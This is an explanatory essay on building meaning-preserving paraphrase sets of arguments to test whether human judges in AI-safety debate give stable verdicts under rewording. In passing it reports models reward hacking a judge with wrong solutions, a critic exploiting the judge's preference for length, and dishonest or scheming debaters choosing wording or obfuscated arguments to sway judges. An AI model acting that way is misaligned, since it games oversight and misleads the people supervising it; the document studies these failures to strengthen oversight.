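# Generating and validating meaning-preserving paraphrase sets of arguments with language models

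## Debate, human judges and the need for reworded arguments

A paraphrase set is a group of texts that make the same argument in different words. It contains the original text, called the source argument, and the reworded versions that a researcher has checked and accepted. A language model used to write these versions, called the rewriting model, can produce them in seconds, so one argument can yield dozens with little effort. Experimenters want paraphrase sets because they help isolate the effect of wording. If people reach different verdicts on two texts that say the same thing, the difference comes from either the wording or chance.

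Much of the current interest comes from AI safety, particularly from debate, a proposal to train AI systems on human verdicts about arguments. The theory behind debate assumes that small disturbances in those verdicts do little harm. It seems to be an open empirical question how much a change in wording alone disturbs the verdicts.

### Debate as a way of supervising AI

Developers train many language models on human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once the answers depend on knowledge the raters lack, training may reward answers that only look right. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight.

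Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a solution in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers to a question. A judge, typically a person with less expertise than either model, reads the exchange and decides which side is right, and the verdict serves as the training reward. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If so, an opponent can expose a debater's false claims, and training should discourage them.

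Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, put this into practice on mathematics problems, with a weaker language model as the judge. One copy of the trained model, "Alice", writes a solution, and another copy, "Bob", writes a critique. The judge model gives eight independent verdicts. Alice's reward is the share that favour Alice, and Bob's is the remainder, so if six verdicts favour Alice, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer when a critic was included, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

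In early runs of that work, which had no word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he was winning on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words. The judge was a model, so this is not evidence about people, but it illustrates the danger. If a judge responds to something in a text other than the argument, training is likely to produce texts that exploit that response.

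### What a human judge sees and reports

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates with people in every role. The questions were about long science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each question had two possible answers, and the judge began by giving a probability for each. In 91% of debates these were between 45% and 55%, so judges usually started with little idea which answer was correct.

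Both debaters then wrote opening statements of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters quoted verbatim from the story. The judge's screen highlighted the quotations in the transcript and listed them again in a side panel, in story order. After each round, the judge could write questions or comments, had to enter new probabilities (for example, 70% for answer A and 30% for answer B), and chose whether to stop or accept a penalty for another round.

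The scoring rule gave judges a reason to report what they believed. A judge who had continued the debate *t* times, and ended with probability *p* on the correct answer, scored

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

A judge who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right gets the best average score by reporting exactly 70%. The second term lowers the score for each additional round. Moving from 70% to 80% certainty improves the expected score by about 0.16, which offsets the penalty for roughly three more rounds.

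A debater's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer, so anything that shifted this probability also affected the reward. If one phrasing of an argument leaves the judge at 70% and another leaves the judge at 60%, the debater scores −0.51 with the first and −0.74 with the second.

Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates, against 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate also helped when the debaters were AIs. The team recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate. Accuracy in the plain debate condition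 rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Both teams tested whether debate helps, but neither measured how much of a verdict was due to the phrasing.

### The stability assumption

A complete argument about a hard question might run to thousands of steps, far more than a person can check. Theorists therefore look for protocols in which a human answers only a few small questions and the rules of the game take care of the rest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out one such protocol. They illustrate it with a literature review: find the studies on caffeine and learning in college students, throw out those with clear methodological flaws, analyse what remains. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of human judgement. In the mathematics, the plan is a computation *M* that runs for *T* steps, and human judgement is an oracle *O*, a black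 box that answers "yes" to a question *z* with some probability. (People disagree, so the answer is partly random.)

Small errors in those probabilities can add up. Suppose *M* asks 100 questions and outputs "yes" only if every answer is "yes". If the oracle always answers "yes", *M* always outputs "yes". If the oracle's probability of answering "yes" drops by 1/*T*, from 1 to 0.99, the probability that *M* outputs "yes" drops from 1 to 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. The same happens in longer computations. With 1,000 questions and a change of 0.001 per answer, the probability again drops to about 0.37.

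To rule out computations like this one, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors require *M* to be *K*-Lipschitz at *O*. For every other oracle *O′*,

$$\sup_x \left|\,\mathbb{P}[M^{O}(x)=1]-\mathbb{P}[M^{O'}(x)=1]\,\right| \;\le\; K\,\sup_z \left|\,\mathbb{P}[O(z)=1]-\mathbb{P}[O'(z)=1]\,\right|.$$

Here 1 stands for "yes", *x* is the problem that *M* works on, and "sup" means the largest value. If another oracle replaces the original, the output probability of *M* may change by at most *K* times the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities on any question. A computation that picks one of its 100 questions at random and returns the answer has *K* = 1. The computation that needs 100 agreeing answers has a *K* of at least 63. Every *T*-step computation meets the condition for some *K* proportional to *T*, so the assumption is restrictive only when *K* is much smaller. The number of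 human answers the protocol needs grows with *K*², so the theorem saves effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

In the literature review example, debater A claims that a human would call a certain study flawed with probability 3/4, and debater B objects. The question then goes to human raters. A wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 3/4, and B wins otherwise. The published protocol sets the tolerance at 1/(4*d*), where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. Even *K* = 1 allows a discrepancy of only 1/600, and the formula for the number of answers needed to check it gives about 20 million. These constants come from a proof rather than a plan for hiring raters, and a machine-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. Still, a wording that shifted the raters' share by one percentage point would move it by six times that tolerance.

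Prover-estimator debate puts the assumption in a different place. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) designed the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to counter obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the false one. The prover splits a claim into *q* subclaims, and the estimator only has to give each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability seems wrong and splits it in the same way. This repeats for *d* levels, until human judgement settles the last small claim.

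For this protocol, stability is a property of the splits. Take any way of introducing errors into the answers to the subclaims such that each answer, looked at on its own, is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such pattern of errors, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. When a claim is true only because all *q* subclaims are true, ρ equals *q*. A majority does better. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, critical flaws would have to turn up in a quarter of those favourable studies before the majority tipped, which gives ρ = 4 whether there are thirty studies or three thousand. (An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error as a result. The July 2026 revision uses the definition given here.)

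The theorem for prover-estimator debate needs stability only for completeness, the guarantee that an honest prover with a correct argument can win. Soundness, the guarantee that an honest estimator can hold its own on average against a dishonest prover, does not depend on it. An unstable argument therefore loses even when it is correct, so the protocol cannot confirm some true answers, which is a milder failure than endorsing false ones. In doubly-efficient debate, both guarantees depend on the Lipschitz condition, so violating it is more serious.

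Errors still grow with a stable split, but more slowly. Suppose unlucky phrasing makes each human answer at the bottom of the tree wrong with probability 1%. With ρ = 4, the bound on the error probability is 4% one level up and 64% three levels up.

It is not known whether real arguments are stable enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lays out the whole chain of claims a developer would have to defend before relying on debate training, with a box for the evidence behind each. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues left the box for stability blank because they were not yet sure how to fill it.

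Stability also doesn't protect against a judge who is reliably wrong. Irving (2025) treats this as a separate problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. He therefore lets the debater who attacks a claim choose up to an ε-fraction of questions and overwrite the human answers to them. The defender can then win only with an argument that holds up under any such changes. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no answer key. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams could sometimes supply better answers for comparison, or that developers could raise ε until the protocol stopped being useful and then lower it slightly.

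Irving himself raises a harder problem, which is that the error rate depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about very few of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer toward those few. The same worry applies to phrasing, because training will push a debater toward whichever wording of a point persuades judges. Adding judges may not help much. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, proposes juries as a partial remedy for systematic error, but only where the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and jurors who all read the same persuasive sentence share at least one source of error.

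### From probabilities to wording

These theorems do not account for wording. In the doubly-efficient model, a question is a string of symbols, and the Lipschitz condition compares two oracles on the same string. It does not limit how differently one oracle may answer two strings that mean the same thing. For example, the computation could have *K* = 1 even if people said "yes" to a question with probability 0.9 and to its paraphrase with probability 0.4.

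A fairly natural way to connect the two is to let *O*(*z*) be the answer people give to a question in its source wording, and *O′*(*z*) the answer they give when it is reworded. The right-hand side of the inequality is then *K* times the largest change that rewording makes to the probability of a "yes". If that change is 0.02 and *K* is 5, the final outcome moves by at most 0.10. If *K* is 50, the bound is 1, which places no limit on the change because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Rewording matters to the theorem only through its effect on the probability of a human "yes", and the size of that effect for a given edit can't be proved, so it has to be measured on people.

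The choice of which probability to measure also matters. The oracle's probability is the chance that a person says "yes", which an experimenter would estimate from the share of raters who do. Michael's judges instead reported their own degree of belief. Suppose ten judges each give an answer a 55% probability and, when forced to choose, all choose it. A rewording that lowers each judge's probability to 45% reduces the average belief by ten points and the share of "yes" verdicts from 100% to zero. If the judges had started at 90%, the same ten-point drop would change no verdicts. Collecting both a choice and a probability from every judge avoids having to guess one from the other.

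The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has asked for roughly this kind of experiment. In *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, it calls for work with human subjects on how small perturbations affect oversight protocols in practice. It lists this among new questions on which it was not aware of prior work. Rewording is only one kind of small perturbation, but it is the one a debater controls most.

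Searches up to December 2026 found no later study that responds to this call by testing human judges with small, meaning-preserving edits. The closest is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). They had language models write debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a weakness in the judge through long-windedness, jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring on what the judge reads first. Each of 369 people judged one debate, either an original or an altered one. Verdicts moved toward the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

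That is decent evidence that presentation moves human judges in a debate, but it doesn't answer AISI's question, because the edits replaced whole speeches. The long-winded versions added a supporting reason and the fallacious ones added bad reasoning, so judges were responding partly to a different argument. The jargon condition is the closest to pure rewording, since the plan for what to argue stayed the same. It shifted verdicts by an estimated 7.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. Liu and colleagues also kept an altered debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models toward the altered side and none away from it. The 8.6 points is therefore an estimate for edits chosen to have an effect, which is perhaps relevant to a scheming debater but not to an ordinary paraphrase.

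Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, however, so some of that gap may come from the stories themselves.

Work on model judges has gone further in testing tiny changes. *Jagged Judges* (2026) describes tests of whether a model's verdict changes when it receives no new information: running the same prompt ten times, adding a random string of 64 characters to the instructions, and swapping the order of two opposing arguments. These tests provide a baseline for measuring the effect of real challenges. None of them rewords an argument, and a person would react to a random string quite differently.

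### The basic experiment

To fill this gap, an experimenter could have a model rewrite one argument several ways and keep the versions that pass a check for sameness of meaning (roughly, that each text commits its reader to everything the other does). Each version would go to a different, randomly assigned group of judges, because someone who has read one version will remember it when reading the next. Everything else, including the opposing speech and the speaking order, would stay the same. The experiment would measure the verdict shift, which is the difference between judges' verdicts on two versions of the same argument.

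Measuring how rewording a debate changes human verdicts takes many judges. Liu and colleagues planned for five people per altered debate. That was enough for their pooled comparison, but the share of "yes" answers for any single version would have a standard error of up to 22 percentage points. Two groups of judges will also differ somewhat even on identical texts, so a serious design needs control groups.

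Here is a small case. The source argument, from a debate over whether to exclude a study, reads: "The trial lost a third of its participants before the exam, so its result is probably unreliable." A rewriting model offers three versions:

- "Because a third of the participants dropped out before the exam, the trial's result is probably not to be trusted."
- "The trial lost a third of its participants before the exam, so its result is unreliable."
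- "The trial lost one third of its participants before the exam, so its result is probably unreliable."

Suppose 60% of judges vote to exclude the study after reading the source, and 70% do after reading the version without "probably". Dropping that word makes the claim stronger, so the ten-point difference may not measure sensitivity to wording. A careful reader might take the extra confidence as a sign that the speaker knows more, or mark it down as overreach. The judges may have responded accurately to an argument that the experimenter had changed. This is the more insidious of the two ways in which the experiment can mislead, because the dropped word is easy to miss in a set of fifty versions and the difference is easy to mistake for an effect of wording. Strength drift, an unintended change in how well the reasons support the conclusion or in how far the text moves its readers, can also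 occur when no word is lost. The version that opens with "Because" puts the reason first and ties it more closely to the conclusion, which some readers may find more convincing.

The version that swaps "a third" for "one third" carries the opposite risk, because it preserves the meaning but tests almost nothing. An experimenter worried about changing the meaning will tend to discard the larger rewrites and keep the smallest ones. Judges then give the same verdicts throughout, and the paper reports that human judgement is stable under rewording, when it has only shown stability under changes that hardly anyone would notice. The Lipschitz condition makes this problem worse, since its right-hand side is the largest difference over all questions. Testing near-copies gives no upper bound on that difference, and averaging over many arguments can hide the one where a phrase changes the judges' verdict.

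Stricter checks remove paraphrases that change an argument's meaning, but they are also likely to remove many of the larger rewordings, which are the ones most worth testing.

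## What it means for a reworded argument to say the same thing

How many rewordings a check removes depends on what its designer counts as the same meaning. Logicians, linguists and experimenters draw the line in different places, and they disagree even about short, ordinary texts. Take this source argument about a bridge:

> The bridge probably failed because two bolts were missing. Inspectors found both holes empty the day before, so the storm alone does not explain the collapse.

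Suppose a rewriting model returns four versions of it:

- R1: "The bridge probably collapsed because two bolts were missing. Inspectors found both holes empty the day before, so the storm alone does not explain the failure."
- R2: "The day before the collapse, inspectors found both bolt holes empty, so the storm does not explain it by itself. Two missing bolts are probably why the bridge failed."
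- R3: "The bridge failed because two bolts were missing. Inspectors found both holes empty the day before, so the storm alone does not explain the collapse."
- R4: "The bridge probably failed because two bolts were missing. Inspectors had already found both holes empty the day before, so the storm alone does not explain the collapse."

R3 and R4 are nearly copies of the source, while R2 restructures both sentences. Even so, R3 is the clearest example of a different argument.

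### Logic, linguistics and purpose

Two statements are logically equivalent if neither could be true while the other was false. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a treatment that has an 85% survival rate if and only if it has a 15% mortality rate. Any statement has endless equivalents, some of them absurd. *Framing Effects and Rationality* (Sher and McKenzie) points out that a quarter-full cup is also "twice as full as a 1/8-full cup".

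This standard is too strict for arguments in some respects. R2 has "bolt holes" where the source has only "holes". Readers will assume that the holes are for the bolts, but the source doesn't logically entail it, so the standard would reject R2.

It is also too loose, because it compares what statements assert and ignores how they support each other. "The inspectors found the holes empty, so the bolts were missing" asserts the same two facts as "The bolts were missing, so the inspectors found the holes empty." But if someone doubts that the bolts were missing, only the first sentence gives them a reason to believe it. The problem is even worse in mathematics, where all theorems are equivalent given the axioms, so you could replace any line of a proof with an unrelated theorem and the result would still pass.

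Linguists usually settle for less than strict equivalence. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) use the term "quasi-paraphrase" for sentences or phrases that convey approximately the same meaning in different words, and they list 25 operations that produce them. Many are harmless, such as replacing "bought" with "acquired", but others would damage an argument, such as turning "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" into "Google bought YouTube", or "at least 23" soldiers killed into "about 25". They also accept "their buses might accommodate 40 students" as a paraphrase of "their buses seat 40 students", because they deliberately ignore changes of modality, meaning how certain, possible or necessary a speaker presents something as being. R3 therefore counts as a paraphrase under their definition.

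Readers seem to be about as lenient. Bhagat and Hovy had two annotators judge ten sentence pairs for most of the operations. The annotators accepted 95% of the approximate numbers and 80% of the changes in modality, compared with 85% of the switches between active and passive. Each figure rests on about twenty judgements, so the differences mean little. Still, an experimenter who only asks raters whether two texts are paraphrases can expect them to accept altered numbers and hedges.

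Researchers have no agreed definition of paraphrasing. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) identifies 25 tasks that researchers call paraphrasing and sorts them into those that demand equivalent meaning and those that need only similar meaning. It places text simplification in the stricter group, yet its example turns "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching" into "He lived in London. He was a teacher", which drops both "chiefly" and "practical". Repeating an argument in new words falls in the looser group. So describing rewordings as "meaning-preserving" tells readers very little unless the paper also states its criteria.

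A more useful approach is to start from what readers will do with the text, and to require the versions to match only where a difference could affect that use. Bhagat and Hovy suggest that the useful kinds of paraphrase depend on the application. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a study of models solving mathematics problems, requires a reworded question to keep the same numbers, constraints and units, and to ask for the same final quantity. The rest of the phrasing can change, since the correct answer stays the same. A script then checks that the same numbers appear in both versions.

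*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) has a different purpose, checking scientific claims against a table or figure. Wu, Ho and colleagues told annotators who couldn't decide about a pair to ask whether any possible evidence would support one version and not the other. Adding "approximately" to "20% better" fails this test, because the new claim is compatible with a wider range of results. Adding "fantastic" to "our method" passes, because no table can show that a method isn't fantastic.

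Their guidelines also allow changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms", as a mere shift in tone. That seems wrong even by their own test. A table in which the method wins on nine datasets and loses on the tenth is evidence against "consistently" but hardly any evidence against "arguably". The four annotators also applied the guidelines differently. One saw a change of meaning in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%.

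When an argument is put to a judge, the purpose is to reach a verdict, and in a debate an opponent is looking for weaknesses. The test could then be whether any fact or objection would damage one version but not the other. R3 fails this test. An opponent who shows there is a small chance that the storm alone brought down the bridge has a good reply to "the bridge failed because two bolts were missing", but not to the source, because its "probably" already allows for that chance.

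### What has to stay fixed in an argument

In practice, an experimenter needs a list of what a paraphrase must preserve, because it is hard to imagine every possible objection. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote one for rewording questions in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, as part of a method for testing models trained on debate transcripts. Their paraphrases must preserve attribution, negation, modality, presuppositions, quantifiers, tense and causal relations, among other things. An argument also has parts that a question may lack, chiefly the steps from reasons to conclusions and the concessions to the other side.

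| What stays fixed | In the bridge argument | A rewording that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Two bolts were missing | "Two bolts were loose" |
| Quantities | Two bolts, both holes, one day before | "Inspectors found holes empty that week" |
| Hedges | "Probably" qualifies the cause | "The bridge may have failed because two bolts were missing" |
| Attributions | Inspectors found the holes empty | "Both holes were empty the day before" |
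| Links from reason to conclusion | The finding is a reason to doubt that the storm was the whole cause | "Inspectors found both holes empty the day before, and the storm alone does not explain the collapse" |
| Concessions | "Alone" allows that the storm contributed | "The storm does not explain the collapse" |
| Stance | The writer favours the bolts as the cause and blames nobody | "Inspectors did nothing but note that both holes were empty" |

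Hedges need particular care because a paraphrase can keep a hedge but change which claim it qualifies. Adding one comma to the source gives "The bridge probably failed, because two bolts were missing." In the source, the failure is known and the cause is likely. With the comma, the failure is only probable, and the missing bolts are evidence that it happened. Both sentences contain "probably", so a script that looked for lost hedges would miss the change.

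Wu's results suggest that small hedges matter to model judges too. The team inserted one cautious word into each claim, then looked separately at the claims where that word did not fall just before a number or comparison. For one model they examined closely, the insertion raised the probability of a "supported" verdict by 1.6 percentage points when the evidence supported the claim and by 2.0 points when it didn't. These effects are small and were measured in models rather than people, but they came from words that the guidelines would mostly allow as changes in tone.

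Attributions are easy to lose because sentences often read better without them. "Both holes were empty" keeps the fact but omits that it came from inspectors. A judge who trusts inspectors now has less reason to believe the claim, and an opponent who could have shown that these inspectors were careless can no longer use that against it. Replacing "so" with "and" similarly removes the statement that one claim follows from another. Most readers would infer the connection anyway, but some wouldn't, and the experimenter can't tell which readers did.

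### What may vary, and who decides

Researchers treat the remaining properties, which are tone, order, emphasis and length, in incompatible ways. Wu and colleagues allowed tone and emphasis to change. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a study of how to identify which model wrote a text, uses paraphrasing instructions that hold tone fixed, and one of them also asks for roughly the same sentence length. Wang and colleagues encouraged changes of focus, clause order and grammatical voice. Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan (2021) went furthest in *ENTRUST* by deliberately changing connotation, rewording arguments in more positive language while keeping the denotation, or literal content, the same. They judged success partly by whether the new version seemed more trustworthy or less frightening.

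Each of these choices suits what the team wanted to learn from a difference in response. Someone who wants to know how far a trained debater could push a judge through wording alone should probably let tone vary, since a debater can choose any tone that works. If judges then swing toward the blunter version, that is a finding. Someone who wants to know whether verdicts are stable when the same case is argued in the same manner should hold tone fixed, because the same swing would be a confounder.

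For human judges of debate, a reasonable starting point is to let order and emphasis vary while holding tone and length roughly constant. Changing the tone can also change properties on the fixed list. For example, "clearly" sounds like a matter of style, but it also makes the speaker seem more confident. Extra length can look like extra support, and the model judge in the training runs by Kenton and colleagues rewarded it heavily. Order should vary because if every reason and conclusion has to stay where it was, paraphrasing is reduced to little more than swapping synonyms, and the experiment is back to testing near-copies.

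Experimenters should record their chosen setting before anyone sees the verdicts. Otherwise, they can too easily exclude an inconvenient paraphrase afterwards by deciding that it changed the emphasis.

### The four versions against the list

R1 passes only because of its context. A bridge can fail without collapsing, for example by cracking so badly that engineers close it, so "the bridge failed" and "the bridge collapsed" aren't equivalent on their own. But the source uses both words for the same event, and so does R1. A reader of either text learns that the bridge failed, that it collapsed and that the missing bolts are the probable cause. Comparing only the first sentences of the two texts would give a misleading result.

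R2 keeps every item on the list. "Probably" still qualifies the cause, "by itself" makes the same concession as "alone", and "so" still marks the inspectors' finding as the reason for the point about the storm. R2 also spells out two things that the source leaves to the reader: that the holes were bolt holes and that "the day before" means the day before the collapse. The order and emphasis have changed. The source opens with its main conclusion and ends on the storm, while R2 opens with the inspection and ends on the bolts. An experimenter who required the emphasis to stay the same would have to reject R2.

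R3 breaks the rule on hedges but changes nothing else. Anyone who accepts R3 has to accept that the missing bolts are at least the probable cause, but someone who accepts the source needn't accept R3. Many versions that say too much have this one-way implication, which makes them hard to spot because everything in the source seems to be in the reworded text.

R4 is difficult because whether it is equivalent to the original depends on what the judges have to decide. It reports the same finding by the same people on the same day, but "had already found" emphasizes that somebody knew about the empty holes while there was still time to act. That emphasis has little bearing on why the bridge fell. If the judges had to decide whether the inspectors were negligent, it would change the stance of the text, and R4 should be removed. Since the debate here is about the cause, R4 stays in the set, with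 a note beside it.

### Equivalent descriptions that change choices

Two wordings with exactly the same content can still get different responses. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) demonstrated this with the famous "Asian disease problem" in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked one group of 152 students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme.

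Another 155 students read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so Tversky and Kahneman called the two problems "effectively identical". Psychologists call such a change in response a framing effect. It violates description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision.

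Some critics deny that the descriptions were equivalent, and McKenzie and colleagues review several of their objections. Anton Kühberger noted that the certain option leaves part of the outcome unstated, and when he stated it in full ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved") the effect disappeared. David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "*at least* 200", which would make the certain option better in one version than in the other. Bart Geurts offered a substitution test that adds "It's good that" before each description of the certain option. A speaker of one resulting sentence welcomes 200 rescues, while a speaker of the other welcomes 400 deaths. The two sentences plainly differ in meaning, so perhaps the descriptions inside them do too.

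Mandel's explanation has not held up well. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated his experiment with about 98 people per condition, compared with about 38 in his, and still found a strong framing effect when the text said "exactly 200". A colleague of theirs who uses "exactly" in a class exercise found that 63% chose the certain option when the text described saving lives and 25% when it described deaths. The replication doesn't address Kühberger's separate point.

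The dispute is a warning for anyone building paraphrase sets. Researchers treated two one-line descriptions as interchangeable for decades, but specialists still disagree about whether they are, and arguments give people far more to disagree about. The number-matching script from the mathematics study would have rejected this pair because one description mentions 200 and the other 400.

### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

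Another reply accepts that the descriptions are logically equivalent but denies that this is enough. Sher and McKenzie (2006) proposed that frames need to be *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which frame the speaker chose. "The glass is half full" and "the glass is half empty" may be true in exactly the same circumstances, but a speaker's choice to say "half full" can be evidence of different things than a choice to say "half empty."

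The argument needs only a little probability theory. Let *C* be some background fact that matters to the listener, and let "A" and "B" be two equivalent ways of describing the situation. If speakers are more likely to say "A" when *C* holds than when it doesn't, then

$$P(C \mid \text{"A"}) > P(C \mid \text{"B"}).$$

Suppose *C* is the claim that a treatment works better than its rivals, and a patient initially thinks *C* is 50% likely. Doctors quote the survival rate 80% of the time when *C* is true and 40% of the time when it is false, and otherwise quote the mortality rate. Hearing the survival rate should raise the patient's estimate to 67%, and hearing the mortality rate should lower it to 25%. A patient who responded identically to both would be ignoring evidence about *C*.

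People do choose their words in this way. In one experiment by Sher and McKenzie, participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% reported the number of black rolls if the die had only one black side, but 36% did if it had five, so they tended to mention the color that came up more often than expected. In another experiment, participants described a research team with a fixed record of successes and failures, and they were much more likely to report the successes if they had read that the team was excellent. Listeners pick up on these habits. When participants had one full glass and one empty one and were asked for "a half-empty cup", they more often handed over the glass that had been full, after pouring some of its contents into the other.

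Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), reviewing the psychology of framing, similarly treat framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. That goes a bit far for the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has properly established that leaked information is relevant there. In a preliminary experiment by Sher and McKenzie, 81% of the people who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But these participants could frame each option separately and tended to describe the gamble in mixed terms. The original problem frames both options in the same way, and it isn't clear what a listener should infer from that.

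*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) provides the evidence most directly relevant to debate. Its six experiments, with 1,211 participants in total, tested whether framing effects arise because people trust the information implied by a speaker's wording. If so, the effects should shrink when the wording stops being trustworthy. They shrank consistently when the speaker and listener were competitors, but only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose a frame.

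The judge knows that each debater wants to win and will describe things accordingly, even though a debater isn't exactly the judge's competitor. That should make word choice a weaker signal than it is between a doctor and a patient. It also suggests that telling judges "a computer picked this wording at random" may not stop them from drawing conclusions from it.

### Does a verdict shift show an error?

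It is tempting to treat any verdict shift within a paraphrase set as a fault in the judges. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If two versions of an argument give the same reasons for the same conclusion, a judge should treat them alike.
2. These two versions give the same reasons for the same conclusion.
3. So if the verdicts on them differ, at least one of the verdicts is an error.

Much of this research relies on something close to the first premise. Wang and colleagues, for example, hold that a reliable model's correct beliefs should stay stable under any variation that preserves meaning and evidence. When applied to people, the premise has at least two exceptions. One is that wording can leak information about the speaker. A judge who notices "had already found" may reasonably infer that the speaker thinks the inspectors were at fault, and this may raise or lower the judge's trust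 in the rest of the account, even though the stated reasons are the same.

The other exception is that a judge may have no exact opinion to be consistent about. McKenzie and colleagues make this point about preferences. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having a precise price at which they would stop wanting it. If one description leads them to pay $14 and another leads them to refuse, neither decision has to be wrong. Similarly, a debate judge might think an answer is "60 to 70% likely" but have to enter a single number on the form. If R2 leads such judges to answer 70 and the source leads them to answer 60, the experiment records a ten-point shift even though no one reported a belief they shouldn't hold.

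The comparison with preferences is imperfect because a debate about a bridge has a correct answer, while there may be no correct price for a hat. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish cases where a person's values don't settle the question from cases where there is a best option but the person can't work out what it is. Debates are usually the second kind. A vague opinion still seems permissible when the evidence is limited, but it becomes harder to defend as the evidence improves.

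Perhaps the judges themselves should decide whether two versions of an argument say the same thing. Daniel Kahneman came to hold a similar view about framing, that the people making a decision should look at both versions and say whether the difference justifies a different choice. He and Tversky believed that most people would be embarrassed by their own inconsistency, but the data are mixed. McKenzie and colleagues showed people both forms of a slightly modified disease problem, and 71% chose the certain option when the text was about saving lives, against 55% when it was about deaths. About a fifth of participants changed their choice with the frame. They rated responding differently to the two forms at 1.3 on average, on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), while everyone else rated it at 0.1. (The figures cover only the 53% who passed a comprehension question.) Asking judges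 about a pair of arguments afterwards takes little effort and is worth doing, but those who were swayed by the wording may be defending themselves.

An experimenter can do the most about the second premise. It is false for R3, so a shift between R3 and the source is not evidence of error. It is true for R1, and for R2 as long as order and emphasis don't count as part of the reasons. Even then, "the same reasons" leaves open whether the texts must be equally persuasive, because two texts may support a conclusion equally well while one persuades more people.

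The premises also don't establish the conclusion. In the basic experiment, each judge reads only one version, so any difference is between two groups, not between one person's responses to two versions. With 50 judges per version and a true "yes" share of 60% in both groups, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so a ten-point shift could easily be chance. Even a real shift wouldn't show which group went wrong. Some readers of the source may never have connected the "holes" with the bolts. R2 makes that connection explicit, so its readers may have judged the argument correctly while the source's readers misunderstood it.

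Debate theory doesn't depend on that conclusion, because the Lipschitz condition concerns only how much people's answers change, whatever the reason. A judge who drops from 70% to 60% because of a reasonable guess about the speaker disturbs the computation as much as one whose answer drops by the same amount because the syntax was confusing. The reasonable guess may even be the bigger problem, since a debater can learn to sound well informed without being so.

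## How language models are instructed to reword arguments

Measuring a verdict shift requires a set of versions of the same argument. The usual method is to give a rewriting model the source argument and some instructions, ask for more versions than the experiment needs, and discard the bad ones. Researchers have mostly done this with test questions, which are shorter than arguments and have known answers, so some of their instructions don't apply to arguments.

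### From a source argument to a set of candidates

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical procedure in *Same Question, Different Answers* to test whether models answer a factual or mathematical question the same way however it is worded. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, a filter removed those that barely differed from the original, and two automatic checks removed those whose meaning had changed. For arguments, it makes sense to write down what must stay fixed before generating any paraphrases.

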